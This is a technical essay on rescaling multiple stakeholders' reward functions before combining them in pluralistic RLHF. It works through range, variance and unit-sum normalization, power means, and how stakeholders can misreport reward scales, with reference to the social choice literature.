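# Normalizing stakeholders' rewards before aggregation, and how each method can be gamed

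## Why stakeholders' rewards need a common scale

Reward normalization rescales several people's numerical scores to a common scale before a rule combines them into one decision. Developers of AI systems face the problem of choosing that scale when they want a single model to serve people who disagree. The usual method for fitting a language model to human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a statistical model learns from the comparisons to score any response, and further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses. Standard RLHF learns one score for everybody, whereas Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, learn a separate score for each party and combine the scores by an explicit rule. Somebody then has to decide how much a point on one party's scale is worth on another's,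 and a party that knows the rule may have reason to misreport its scale.

A developer who fits one score to many people's comparisons has already adopted an aggregation rule, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. The rule is implicit and depends on whose labels the developer sampled and on the statistical model behind the fit.

A stakeholder is a person or group whose preferences count towards the result. An option is anything the combining rule can choose, such as a response, a policy (a rule for how a system acts in each situation) or a whole trained model. A stakeholder's reward function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the stakeholder likes better. A misreport is a false reward function that a stakeholder submits to get a better outcome.

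Take two stakeholders and five options, with invented numbers:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Sum | 30 | 19 | 101 | 40 | 0 |

C has the highest sum by a wide margin, although stakeholder 1 gives it only one point out of ten. It wins only because stakeholder 2 uses larger numbers. If stakeholder 1 multiplies all its scores by 100, nobody's preferences change, but A wins with 1,020 against 200 for C. A factor of 9 would have been enough (110 against 109).

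### The free unit and the free zero

In reinforcement learning, a reward function usually scores single steps of behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a map from a state, an action and the next state to a real number. The value of a whole course of behaviour is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. Only these totals matter for combining stakeholders' rewards, and the scores in the table represent them.

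If a stakeholder replaces every score $r(x)$ with $a \cdot r(x) + b$, where $a$ is positive, its ranking of the options stays the same. Its ranking of lotteries over options also stays the same, because each lottery's expected score changes in the same way. For example, Stakeholder 1 values B as much as a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of E, because 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Multiplying its scores by 100 and adding 7 gives both B and the lottery a score of 907. Squaring its scores would also preserve its ranking of the options, but it would then prefer the lottery (90) to B (81).

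Changing the unit and zero of a reward function is called a positive affine transformation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that these are the only transformations that preserve preferences over lotteries, and Skalse and colleagues extend the result to reward functions. An honest stakeholder could therefore submit any of infinitely many equally correct reward functions, one for each choice of unit and zero.

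Differences in scale are a serious problem when rewards are summed. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) observe in *Policy Aggregation* that doubling one agent's reward function can change which policy has the highest total, even though that agent's own best policy stays the same. Watching the agent doesn't reveal which reward function is right, because it would act the same way under both.

Comparison data can reveal the sizes of reward gaps but, as Skalse and colleagues stress, only by assuming a form for the noise in people's choices. The Bradley–Terry model, standard in RLHF, assumes that the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ rises with the gap $r(x) - r(y)$ along an S-shaped curve. Somebody who picks $x$ 95% of the time therefore has a larger gap than somebody who picks it 60% of the time. Skalse and colleagues' version of the model multiplies each gap by a parameter for how consistent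 the person is, so doubling a person's rewards and halving their consistency would leave the same probability of each label. Fixing the parameter at one value for everybody provides a common unit of sorts, but it assigns larger rewards to a careful labeller than to a careless one with the same preferences, and it is hard to see why consistent labelling should give somebody more influence.

The zero is even less well determined, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Rawat gives a small example using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. For an engine with low mileage, the true reward is 1 for keeping it and −0.5 for replacing it, while the rewards implicit in the resulting policy are 0.24 and −1.26. Both are 0.76 too low, but the gap is still 1.5. For an engine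 with high mileage, the rewards shift up by 0.10 instead, so even a single stakeholder's zero can differ between situations.

People have long disputed whether anything could supply the missing unit. Kenneth Arrow, whose work founded modern social choice theory, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* contrasts this with Amartya Sen's argument that a planner who ranks social outcomes may still need comparable measures of welfare. A developer who adds up rewards sides with Sen in practice, whether or not they have such a measure.

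### The power mean

The sum is only one way to combine scores. A wider family, the power mean, has a single parameter $p$. For positive scores $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ it is

$$M_p(v) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ the power mean is the ordinary mean, which ranks options exactly as the sum does. As $p$ approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, $(v_1 v_2 \cdots v_n)^{1/n}$, so its value at $p = 0$ is defined to be that mean, which economists call Nash welfare. As $p$ goes to minus infinity it approaches the smallest score, so the best option is the one whose worst-off stakeholder does best.

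Lower values of $p$ favour compromise. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, one party scores three options 1, ½ and 0, and another scores them 0, ½ and 1. The ordinary mean is ½ for all three, so it ranks them equally. The geometric mean and the minimum are both ½ for the middle option and 0 for the others.

When $p$ is at or below 0, the scores must be positive. A score of zero causes division by zero when $p$ is negative, and at $p = 0$ it makes the whole product zero regardless of the other stakeholders' scores. Zhong and colleagues add the same fixed constant to every party's rewards to keep them all above zero. The constant cancels out of every comparison, so preference data can't determine what it should be. Yet they note that a different constant may change which policy maximizes welfare, and their performance guarantees are conditional on the one they fixed.

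The exponent $p$ of the power mean determines whether a stakeholder's choice of unit or zero can change the winner. At $p = 1$, which ranks options as a plain sum would, adding $b$ to one stakeholder's scores adds $b/n$ to the mean of every option. This doesn't change the winner, so only the unit matters. At $p = 0$, multiplying one stakeholder's scores by $a$ multiplies the geometric mean of every option by $a^{1/n}$. This doesn't change the winner either, so only the zero matters. Both choices matter at every other value of $p$ and for the minimum. Zhong and colleagues state that, within this family, only $p = 0$ is independent of individual units and only $p = 1$ is independent of individual zeros.

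Adding 1 to every score in the running example makes the geometric mean usable. The product of the two scores is then 231 for A and 202 for C, so A wins. But the zero point of stakeholder 1's scale is arbitrary, so stakeholder 1 could just as well have added 2, in which case the products would be 252 for A and 303 for C, and C would win.

Nash's bargaining rule doesn't depend on the zero or the unit of any stakeholder's scale. It subtracts from each stakeholder's score the score of a fallback, the outcome if bargaining fails, and maximizes the product of the differences. A constant added to all of one stakeholder's scores cancels in the subtraction, and a positive multiplier scales every option's product equally, so neither changes which option wins. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) accordingly lists the rule as invariant to affine transformations, and lists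 the egalitarian rule, which maximizes the smallest difference, as not invariant. Under the egalitarian rule, the subtraction removes the effect of each scale's zero, but the unit still matters. Nash's rule does require somebody to choose the fallback, and the product makes sense only for options that every stakeholder prefers to it. It isn't obvious whether the fallback for a language model should be a refusal, the model before training, or something else.

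### What a false unit or a false zero buys

Without normalization, the effect of a false unit has an exact form. Let stakeholder 1 report $k$ times its true positive scores. Its term in the power mean becomes

$$(k v_1)^p = k^p\, v_1^{\,p},$$

so the result is the same as if stakeholder 1 had reported truthfully and the developer had given it a weight of $k^p$.

| $p$ | Weight after multiplying by 100 | Weight after dividing by 100 |
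|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.01 | 100 |

Ties aside, putting more weight on a stakeholder never leads to an option they score lower. If raising the weight on stakeholder 1 changes the winner, the new winner must gain more from the extra weight than the old one, so stakeholder 1 must score it higher. A stakeholder can therefore benefit from inflating their rewards when $p$ is above 0 and from shrinking them when $p$ is below 0, while neither makes a difference at $p = 0$. Because the rule doesn't cap $k$, there is also no natural stopping point.

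Aziz (2019) describes the same pattern in terms of fairness in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*. Maximizing the sum of utilities favours the agent whose utilities are scaled up the most, and maximizing the minimum favours the agent whose utilities are scaled down the most. Scaling does not affect which outcome maximizes the product. He notes that when dividing goods, maximizing the sum gives every item to an agent who reports the highest utility for each one.

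The example, with 1 added to every score, shows the reversal under the minimum. With truthful reports, A has the highest minimum, 11, while C has 2. If stakeholder 1 multiplies its scores by 100, as it did to win A under the raw sum, stakeholder 2's score becomes the lower one for every option. C then wins with a minimum of 101, although stakeholder 1 barely likes it. Stakeholder 2 could have caused the same result by dividing its own scores by 100, since only the ratio between the two units matters.

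When $p$ is below 1, a stakeholder can make the gaps between its scores count for more by setting a false zero, which means subtracting a constant from all its scores. This works because the slope of the power mean is proportional to $v^{p-1}$, which rises as the score $v$ falls, so a one-point gain counts for more when the stakeholder's score is lower. In the geometric-mean calculation above, stakeholder 1's scores for A and C were 12 and 3 with 2 added, a ratio of 4. With 1 added they were 11 and 2, a ratio of 5.5. The gap was nine points both times, but the larger ratio moved the win from C to A. At $p = 1$ the slope is constant, so subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking. When $p$ is 0 or below, scores must be positive, which limits how much a stakeholder can subtract, but one that pushes its lowest score close to zero can nearly veto that option.

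### What normalization takes away

Normalization uses a formula to set the unit and zero of each stakeholder's scores, so the stakeholder can't choose them. Range normalization puts each stakeholder's worst option at 0 and best at 1, and variance normalization gives everybody's scores the same spread. Both cancel any multiplier or constant in the reported scores. For example, Stakeholder 1's scores of 10, 9, 1, 0, 0 and its inflated scores of 1,000, 900, 100, 0, 0 both become 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 under range normalization. Aziz's standard reasons for normalizing include preventing this trivial scaling and the idea that voters have a roughly equal say when each has a total of 1 to spread over the alternatives.

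The choice of normalization formula still affects who has more influence. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder's preferences as a list of weights on features of the decision, scales each list to Euclidean length 1, and then averages the lists. The paper acknowledges that this "requires fixing a common normalization" and that weights with a sum of 1 could serve instead. Somebody who cares about a single feature has weights of 1 and 0 under either formula, but somebody who cares equally about two has weights of 0.71 and 0.71 at length 1, which are 41% larger than the 0.5 and 0.5 they would have at sum 1.

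Alamdari and colleagues avoid adding rewards by adapting voting rules to policies. Under one of their rules, a policy's score from an agent is the share of all possible policies, including randomized ones, that the agent likes less. Misreporting the unit or zero point of an agent's rewards doesn't change its ranking of policies, but the agent can still submit a false ranking. Agents can manipulate normalized rewards in a similar way.

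Stakeholders can still misreport the spacing between options after their rewards are rescaled. Stakeholder 1's true score for B is nine-tenths of the way up from E to A. If it reports 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 instead, B falls to the bottom and stays there under any rescaling, because multiplying and shifting preserve the ratios between gaps. The report implies that stakeholder 1 would be no happier with B than with E. To catch the lie, a developer would have to know how stakeholder 1 really compares B with a gamble between A and E, and the developer's only record of that is the report itself.

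## Range normalization and relative utilitarianism

Range normalization, which puts a stakeholder's worst option at 0 and best at 1, has this formula for a reward function $r$:

$$\hat r(x) = \frac{r(x) - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}.$$

Here $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the stakeholder's lowest and highest scores over the reference set, the options the developer uses to measure the scale. In the running example, the reference set is all five options. A stakeholder who scores every option equally would cause a division by zero, so *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2023) sets all of that stakeholder's normalized scores to 0, which leaves them with no effect on the result.

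Economists call the rule that adds up these scores relative utilitarianism. It is range normalization followed by a sum or, in terms of the power mean, range normalization at $p = 1$.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

A wins, although C had the highest raw sum. The margin is narrow, because stakeholder 1 would lose 0.9 and stakeholder 2 would gain 0.8 in a move from A to C.

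A developer could also combine the same scores with a different rule. Taking the minimum also selects A, whose lowest score is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for B and C. At $p = 0$, D's combined score is zero because stakeholder 1 gives it zero, even though stakeholder 2 gives it 0.4.

Stakeholder 1's score of 0.9 for B means that it values B as much as a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of its worst option. Relative utilitarianism therefore measures everyone's gains in the same unit, the chance of getting one's best option instead of one's worst, and treats that unit as worth the same for each stakeholder. The arguments for and against the rule are mostly about whether this equal treatment is reasonable.

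### The axiomatic case

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, start from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. It concerns a group of individuals and a planner who chooses for them, all with preferences over lotteries that obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Harsanyi showed that if the planner follows the Pareto principle, preferring whatever everybody prefers, the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, but his theorem doesn't fix the weights.

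Any such sum is also a weighted sum of range-normalized scores, because multiplying a normalized score by the stakeholder's range recovers the original score up to a constant. In the running example, the raw sum gives stakeholder 1 a weight of 10 and stakeholder 2 a weight of 100. Relative utilitarianism gives both a weight of 1, and the axiomatic arguments are attempts to derive this equality from principles that look less arbitrary.

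Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the rule from weakened versions of the axioms in Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking can satisfy all of his axioms. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the social ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals compare those two. Under this axiom, a planner can't take into account how strongly somebody prefers A to C, because measuring that strength requires a third option for comparison. Dhillon and Mertens's main change is to drop the requirement that social preferences ignore intensity.

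Relative utilitarianism violates Arrow's axiom. If stakeholder 1 disliked E a little more and scored it −2 instead of 0, the stakeholder's range would grow from 10 to 12 and their normalized score for C would rise from 0.1 to 0.25. C would then beat A by 1.25 to 1.2, although nobody had changed their mind about A and C.

Dhillon and Mertens replace Arrow's axiom with one they call independence of redundant alternatives. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, states a similar condition. An option is redundant if there is a lottery over the other options that everyone considers exactly as good. If people's preferences change only about redundant options, and those options stay redundant, the planner's ranking of the other options must not change.

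Adding a sixth option, F, to the running example shows what the condition excludes. At first both stakeholders think F is exactly as bad as E and score it 0. Later both come to see it as equivalent to a coin flip between C and E, so stakeholder 1 scores it 0.5 and stakeholder 2 scores it 50. F is redundant both before and after the change. The ranges stay at 10 and 100, so A still beats C by 1.2 to 1.1. If the developer had instead divided each stakeholder's scores by their total, C would have won at first, when the totals were 20 and 170. With the new scores for F, the totals would be 20.5 and 220, and A would win by 0.58 to 0.50. A change of opinion about a redundant option would have switched the winner.

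The requirement that redundant options not affect the weights forces the 0-to-1 scale. The Pareto principle and the freedom to choose a unit already imply that a stakeholder who doubles every score must get half the weight, so the weight has to be one over some measure of how large the scores are, such as the range, the total or the standard deviation. Redundant options can move between the extremes without changing the weights, so the measure can't depend on the middle scores, which leaves the distance between the extremes. In Dhillon's theorem, the weight is the inverse of this range. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) extends the idea to people who disagree about probabilities, and arrives at a planner who averages their beliefs and sums their 0-to-1 utilities.

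Börgers and Choo separate the steps more clearly. They imagine an observer who watches a planner choose and works out the planner's rate of exchange between two people. This rate is how much of one person's chance of their best option the planner would give up to raise another person's chance of theirs by a small amount, when everybody else is indifferent. A planner who uses the raw sum in the running example reveals that one point on stakeholder 2's 0-to-1 scale is worth ten points on stakeholder 1's. Börgers and Choo then restrict how the exchange rate may vary.

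- Separability requires the rate between two people to depend on the preferences of those two alone. Each person's weight can then depend only on that person's own preferences, so a planner can't give extra weight to somebody for being in a minority.
- Invariance requires the rate to stay fixed when one person changes their view of a redundant option. Each person's weight is then a constant, so a planner can't mark somebody down for bad taste.
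- Anonymity requires the planner to treat people symmetrically, which makes the constants equal.

Börgers and Choo stress that they describe how a planner might behave and take no position on whether the planner should. Their proof requires at least three people, more than six times as many options as people, and no two people with identical preferences. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a developer with two stakeholders and five options, though a developer choosing among millions of possible responses could meet the numerical conditions.

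Dhillon's own derivation contains an error. Her 1998 article, the published successor of the working paper, used an "extended Pareto" axiom: if a society divides into two groups, and the combined preferences of each group favour one lottery over another, society must favour it too. Theorem 1(A) stated that, under this axiom, each person's weight depends only on that person's preferences, provided the society's preferences are varied enough. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, showed that the theorem is false as she stated it, after confirming with Dhillon that they had read its conditions correctly. They don't know whether the main result can be repaired, and Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, still describe the question as open.

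The failed step in Dhillon's proof seems to weaken the case for relative utilitarianism only slightly. Dhillon and Mertens reach the same rule without extended Pareto, using a continuity axiom and a weak monotonicity axiom. Börgers and Choo also found a mistake in that article, a remark that monotonicity implies separability, which an example two pages later disproves. But the article uses that example to show why its theorem needs continuity, and Börgers and Choo don't dispute the theorem. Their own proof assumes separability, so it doesn't need the step that failed in Dhillon's. Peitler and Schlag note that Dhillon and Mertens's result gives no formula for cases where individuals have identical or exactly opposite preferences.

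Karni and Weymark's approach is much simpler. They consider a pair of lotteries over which two people disagree and everyone else is indifferent, and measure the strength of each one's preference by the difference between that person's 0-to-1 scores for the two lotteries. Their impartiality axiom requires the planner to be indifferent between the lotteries when the two strengths are equal.

The running example contains such a pair. A coin flip between A and B scores 0.95 for stakeholder 1 and 0.15 for stakeholder 2, while C scores 0.1 and 1. Going from the coin flip to C lowers stakeholder 1's score by 0.85 and raises stakeholder 2's by 0.85, so the planner must be indifferent. By Harsanyi's theorem the planner maximizes some weighted sum, so indifference means $0.85\,w_1 = 0.85\,w_2$, and the weights are equal. We can also find the winner without the weights. Both stakeholders prefer A to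 B, so both prefer A to the coin flip. The coin flip ties with C, so A beats C.

The 0-to-1 scale enters this proof through the definition of strength, and no later step requires it. If Karni and Weymark had measured strength by scores that add up to 1, the same argument would have produced equal weights on those scores. They call their measure a normative judgment and describe their defences of it as contentious. The first defence is that a difference in the probability of one's best option is a natural gauge of intensity. The other two are that expected utilities are easy to compute, and that two equally strong claims remain equally strong when the lotteries are partly mixed together. These two count against squaring or cubing the scores, but they hold equally well for any other choice of unit, so only the first defence favours 0 to 1 in particular. The redundancy axiom seems to me the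 better support for the scale, since it rules out rival scales by a condition that somebody could accept before knowing which scale it selects.

### Unequal stakes

Range normalization gives a stakeholder who barely cares the same influence as one who cares a great deal. If one stakeholder's scores for two responses are 3.000 and 3.001, the formula turns them into 0 and 1. If the scores were exactly equal, the stakeholder would have no influence. But a reward model fitted to noisy comparisons will almost never return exact ties, so noise could give full weight to a stakeholder who is indifferent.

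This objection is old. In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) trace the 0-to-1 scale back at least to Arrow's 1951 book and note that economists have criticized it almost as often as they have proposed it. They cite Luce and Raiffa's example of a rich and a poor person who face small gambles over one dollar. Winning the dollar raises each person's utility from 0 to 1, although the poor person presumably needs it more.

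Peitler and Schlag use an example by Pearce to illustrate both the problem and one reply to it. Five kindergarten children face two options. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If the reference set contains only x and y, every child scores one of them 1 and the other 0, so range normalization amounts to a majority vote and x wins by four to one. The reply is to add to the reference set, for each of the first four children, an option in which that child dies. These options needn't be available, since they serve only to widen the scale. Losing one toy then lowers a child's score by perhaps 0.001. The total for x is still 4, but the total for y is now 4.996, so y wins.

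On this reply, unequal stakes arise because the reference set is too narrow. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out that Dhillon and Mertens assume a set wide enough to include each person's best and worst alternative in a "universal" set. The reply depends heavily on this assumption, which a developer who normalizes over a handful of candidate responses hasn't met, and choosing a better set is a separate problem. Even a wide set doesn't help if people's extremes really differ in size. It gives the right answer in Pearce's example because death is about equally bad for all five children.

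Another reply is that the extremes may differ but should be treated as equal anyway, on grounds of fairness. Fleurbaey and Zuber attribute this view to Isbell and to Segal. Karni and Weymark share it, following the economist Lionel Robbins, who held that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their rule treats people as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". The position is coherent, but it answers the objection only for people who already think such differences shouldn't count. It is also more attractive for whole lives than for single decisions, because equal capacity for well-being over a lifetime doesn't imply that two people stand to gain equally from the wording of one response.

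A more practical defence is that the developer often has no better information. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* points out that choice behaviour alone can't show that stakeholder 2 has ten times as much at stake as stakeholder 1, so a developer who wants to weight by stakes must get that information elsewhere.

Sometimes a meaningful common scale is available. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) considers two agents who bargain over a single item that one values at $100 and the other at $50. If those are the amounts each would really pay, giving the item to the first agent seems reasonable. A rule that ignores units loses this useful information, because it must treat the case as if both agents valued the item at $50. But money is a poor guide to need, because it counts a one-dollar gain the same for the rich person in Luce and Raiffa's example as for the poor one.

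Fleurbaey and Zuber also object that scores derived from lotteries mix how much somebody likes an option with how much they dislike gambling. Stakeholder 1's 0.9 for B might mean that B is nearly as good as A, or that stakeholder 1 is cautious and wants a 90% chance of A before giving up a guaranteed B. When the options are levels of consumption, the 0-to-1 scale gives a cautious person priority over a bolder one at low levels and the reverse at high levels. The point where the priority switches depends on the exact shapes of their utility curves. Fleurbaey and Zuber would instead equalize everybody's utility and marginal utility at the poverty line. For risk-averse people, this guarantees that anybody below the line has priority over anybody above it. The poverty line has no obvious counterpart when the options are responses from a language model.

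### Other symmetric scales

Even if the developer aims only for fairness between stakeholders and ignores how much each has at stake, that aim doesn't require scaling everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1. Amartya Sen objected in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that other scales treat people just as symmetrically. One is unit-sum normalization, which divides each stakeholder's non-negative scores by their total so that they add up to 1.

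| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.118 | 0.059 | 0.588 | 0.235 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.618 | 0.509 | 0.638 | 0.235 | 0 |

C now wins because stakeholder 1 likes two options almost equally and has to divide its total between them, while stakeholder 2 can put more than half of its total on C. Each formula treats all stakeholders alike, so symmetry is no reason to prefer one formula over the other.

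Unit-sum normalization cancels a multiplier on a stakeholder's scores but not an added constant. If stakeholder 2 adds 100 to each of its scores, its preferences don't change, but its normalized gap between C and A shrinks from 0.47 to 0.12 and A wins comfortably. Subtracting each stakeholder's minimum first fixes this, and in the table both minimums are already 0. The result still depends on middle scores, as seen with option F, which gives somebody who accepts the redundancy axiom a reason to prefer range normalization. Somebody else might answer that middle scores should matter, because range normalization gives an advantage to stakeholders whose scores sit at the two ends, which is the main argument for variance normalization.

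Aziz lists seven reasons that researchers give, or could give, for normalizing utilities, and most of them support unit-sum at least as well as range normalization. One reason, besides fairness and anti-scaling, is that the share of an agent's greatest possible happiness may matter more than the amount. The two scales agree on this share when the task is to divide goods and utilities add up across items. An agent whose item values sum to 1 gets 1 for everything and 0 for nothing, so its bundle scores already run from 0 to 1. The scales differ when a group must choose one option from a list. Another reason is that a normalized utility can express how certain an agent is of liking something. A third, which Aziz calls somewhat "self-serving", is that without bounds on utilities researchers could prove few useful guarantees about how close a rule comes to the best total.

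His own addition is more interesting because it doesn't require comparing utilities between people. If an option reaches a fraction $\alpha$ of the highest normalized total, no other option can give every stakeholder at least $1/\alpha$ times as much, and somebody more than that. B's total of 1.0 is five-sixths of A's 1.2, which is the highest. An option that gave both stakeholders at least 1.2 times what B gives, and one of them more, would have a total above 1.2, so no such option exists. A is better than B for both, but it gives stakeholder 1 only 1.11 times as much. The guarantee still holds if a stakeholder multiplies all its scores by a constant, since the ratios stay the same. But the proof doesn't depend on the scores running from 0 to 1, so it works for unit-sum scores too.

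The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes the strongest claim for 0-to-1 scaling in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995). He argues, without any premise about fairness, that it is the only correct way to compare how well satisfied two people's preferences are. If utility represents only preference, a person at the bottom of their ranking has no preferences satisfied. Two people at the bottom are therefore equally well off in this sense, as are two people at the top. Anyone who replies that one person's bottom is lower than another's is using a different idea of welfare, such as pleasure or pain. The comparison requires utilities with an upper and a lower bound, since otherwise everybody is infinitely far from both ends.

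Hausman thinks the comparisons this scale yields are often implausible as judgments of who is better off. For instance, people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off because their actual situation is further from the top of their scale. He concludes that well-being can't consist in the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub (1996), in a critical note also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the uniqueness of the 0-to-1 rule fail, and that his test for theories of well-being, if sound, would also undermine other plausible conceptions of the good.

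Even if Hausman is right, his argument gives limited support to range normalization as a developer would use it. His scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, and he distinguishes it from one that assigns 0 and 1 to the worst and best options in a particular decision. A stakeholder who gets the worst of five candidate responses may still have most of their preferences satisfied.

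## Variance normalization

Range normalization sets a stakeholder's scale by two scores, the highest and the lowest. Variance normalization uses all of them. It subtracts the stakeholder's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from the mean:

$$\tilde r(x) = \frac{r(x)-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(r(x_i)-\mu\bigr)^2}.$$

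Here $n$ is the number of options in the reference set. Every stakeholder's rescaled scores have a mean of 0 and a variance ($\sigma^2$) of 1.

In the running example, variance normalization gives the same result whether we start from the raw scores or the 0-to-1 scores. On the 0-to-1 scale, stakeholder 1 has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.452, and stakeholder 2 has a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.356. The rescaled scores are below. We computed the sums before rounding.

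| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 1.33 | 1.11 | −0.66 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Stakeholder 2 | −0.39 | −0.68 | 1.86 | 0.17 | −0.96 |
| Sum | 0.93 | 0.43 | 1.19 | −0.72 | −1.84 |

C wins, whereas A won under range normalization, because the divisors differ. Compared with range normalization, a point from stakeholder 2 counts 0.452/0.356 = 1.27 times as much as a point from stakeholder 1. Moving from A to C lowers stakeholder 1's score by 0.9 points and raises stakeholder 2's by 0.8, so C wins once that ratio exceeds 1.125. Subtracting the means lowers every option's sum by the same amount, so it can't change the winner, although the negative scores do cause trouble once $p$ is below 1.

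Stakeholder 1 has the larger standard deviation because it scores A and B high and the other three options low, which puts every score far from the mean. Stakeholder 2 puts four options in the lower 40% of its range and only C above them. When five scores are rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, their standard deviation must be between 0.316 (one score at each end and three exactly in the middle) and 0.490 (two scores at one end and three at the other). Stakeholder 1 is near the top of that interval and stakeholder 2 is in the lower part.

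The two rules always agree when there are only two options, but they can differ much more when there are more. With 200 options, rewards that span the full scale from 0 to 1 can have a standard deviation anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5, so one stakeholder can get ten times the weight of another.

### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) make the main philosophical case for variance normalization in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They write mostly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory scores the options by the strength of the reasons for choosing them, and the person has some credence, or degree of belief, in each theory. The person should pick the option with the highest credence-weighted score, but the theories' scores share no common unit. This is formally the same as the developer's problem,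 with theories in place of stakeholders and credences in place of weights.

Their principle of equal say requires theories with equal credence to have, in some sense, equal influence over the person's decisions. A careless choice of units can badly violate this principle. Total utilitarianism values the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism values the average. If the person matches the two theories' units for a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism will determine almost every real decision about population, because it adds up well-being across billions of people. Matching the units for a world of $10^{100}$ people gives nearly all the influence to average utilitarianism.

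Cotton-Barratt and colleagues then compare how different scales affect preferences of different shapes. A bipolar theory scores nearly all options at one of two levels. Their example is a view on which violating rights is wrong, everything else is permissible, and differences within each group are tiny. An outlier theory scores most options about the same, with a few extremely good and a few extremely bad ones. Range normalization gives both theories the same distance between their best and worst options. Options on opposite sides of the bipolar theory's dividing line then differ by almost the whole range, while most options differ very little under the outlier theory.

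Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose value ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalization makes lying as bad under absolutism as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under utilitarianism. If her family is four people and the utilitarian scale is 20 billion lives long, lying gains $0.99 \times 4/(2 \times 10^{10})$, or about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, in expected normalized value and loses 0.01. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and they note that she would have to do so even with a credence of 0.000001% in absolutism.

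Variance normalization solves the problem in this example only if extreme options are very rare. Suppose the absolutist theory divides the reference set evenly, so that its standard deviation is half its range. With the same four lives at stake, Sophie may lie only if the utilitarian standard deviation is below about 200 lives. If just one option in a quadrillion involved ten billion lives, it would raise that standard deviation to about 316 lives. The result also depends on the developer's separate choice to measure the scales over many decisions. If Sophie measured them over only her two options at the door, each theory would score one option 0 and the other 1, and utilitarianism, with 99% of her credence, would win under either rule.

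The same method counts against unit-sum normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that Sen's proposal equalizes the distance from the worst score to the mean, provided everybody scores the same number of options. It therefore gives more weight to preferences with most scores near the bottom than to the reverse preferences. Stakeholder 2's 0-to-1 scores add up to 1.7, so unit-sum multiplies them by 0.59. A stakeholder with the opposite preferences would have scores that add up to 3.3, which unit-sum would multiply by 0.30. It is hard to see why reversing somebody's preferences should nearly halve their influence. Range and variance normalization both give the two stakeholders equal weight.

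### Distance from indifference

Cases like Sophie's suggest that range normalization can be unfair, but they don't show that variance normalization is the right replacement. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore give two formal definitions of equal say.

A theory that is indifferent between all options never affects the decision, so it has no say. The first definition of equal say therefore measures a theory's say by how far its scores are from indifference. A theory's scores for $n$ options are the coordinates of a point in $n$-dimensional space, and indifferent theories lie on the line where all coordinates are equal. Theories have equal say when their normalized scores are all the same distance from this line.

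The result depends on how distance is measured:

- Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. The nearest indifferent function gives every option the mean score, and the distance to it is $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$. Since $\sqrt n$ is the same for everybody, equal distances mean equal variances.
- The second distance adds up the absolute differences. The nearest indifferent function now gives every option the median score, so the rule equalizes the mean absolute deviation from the median.
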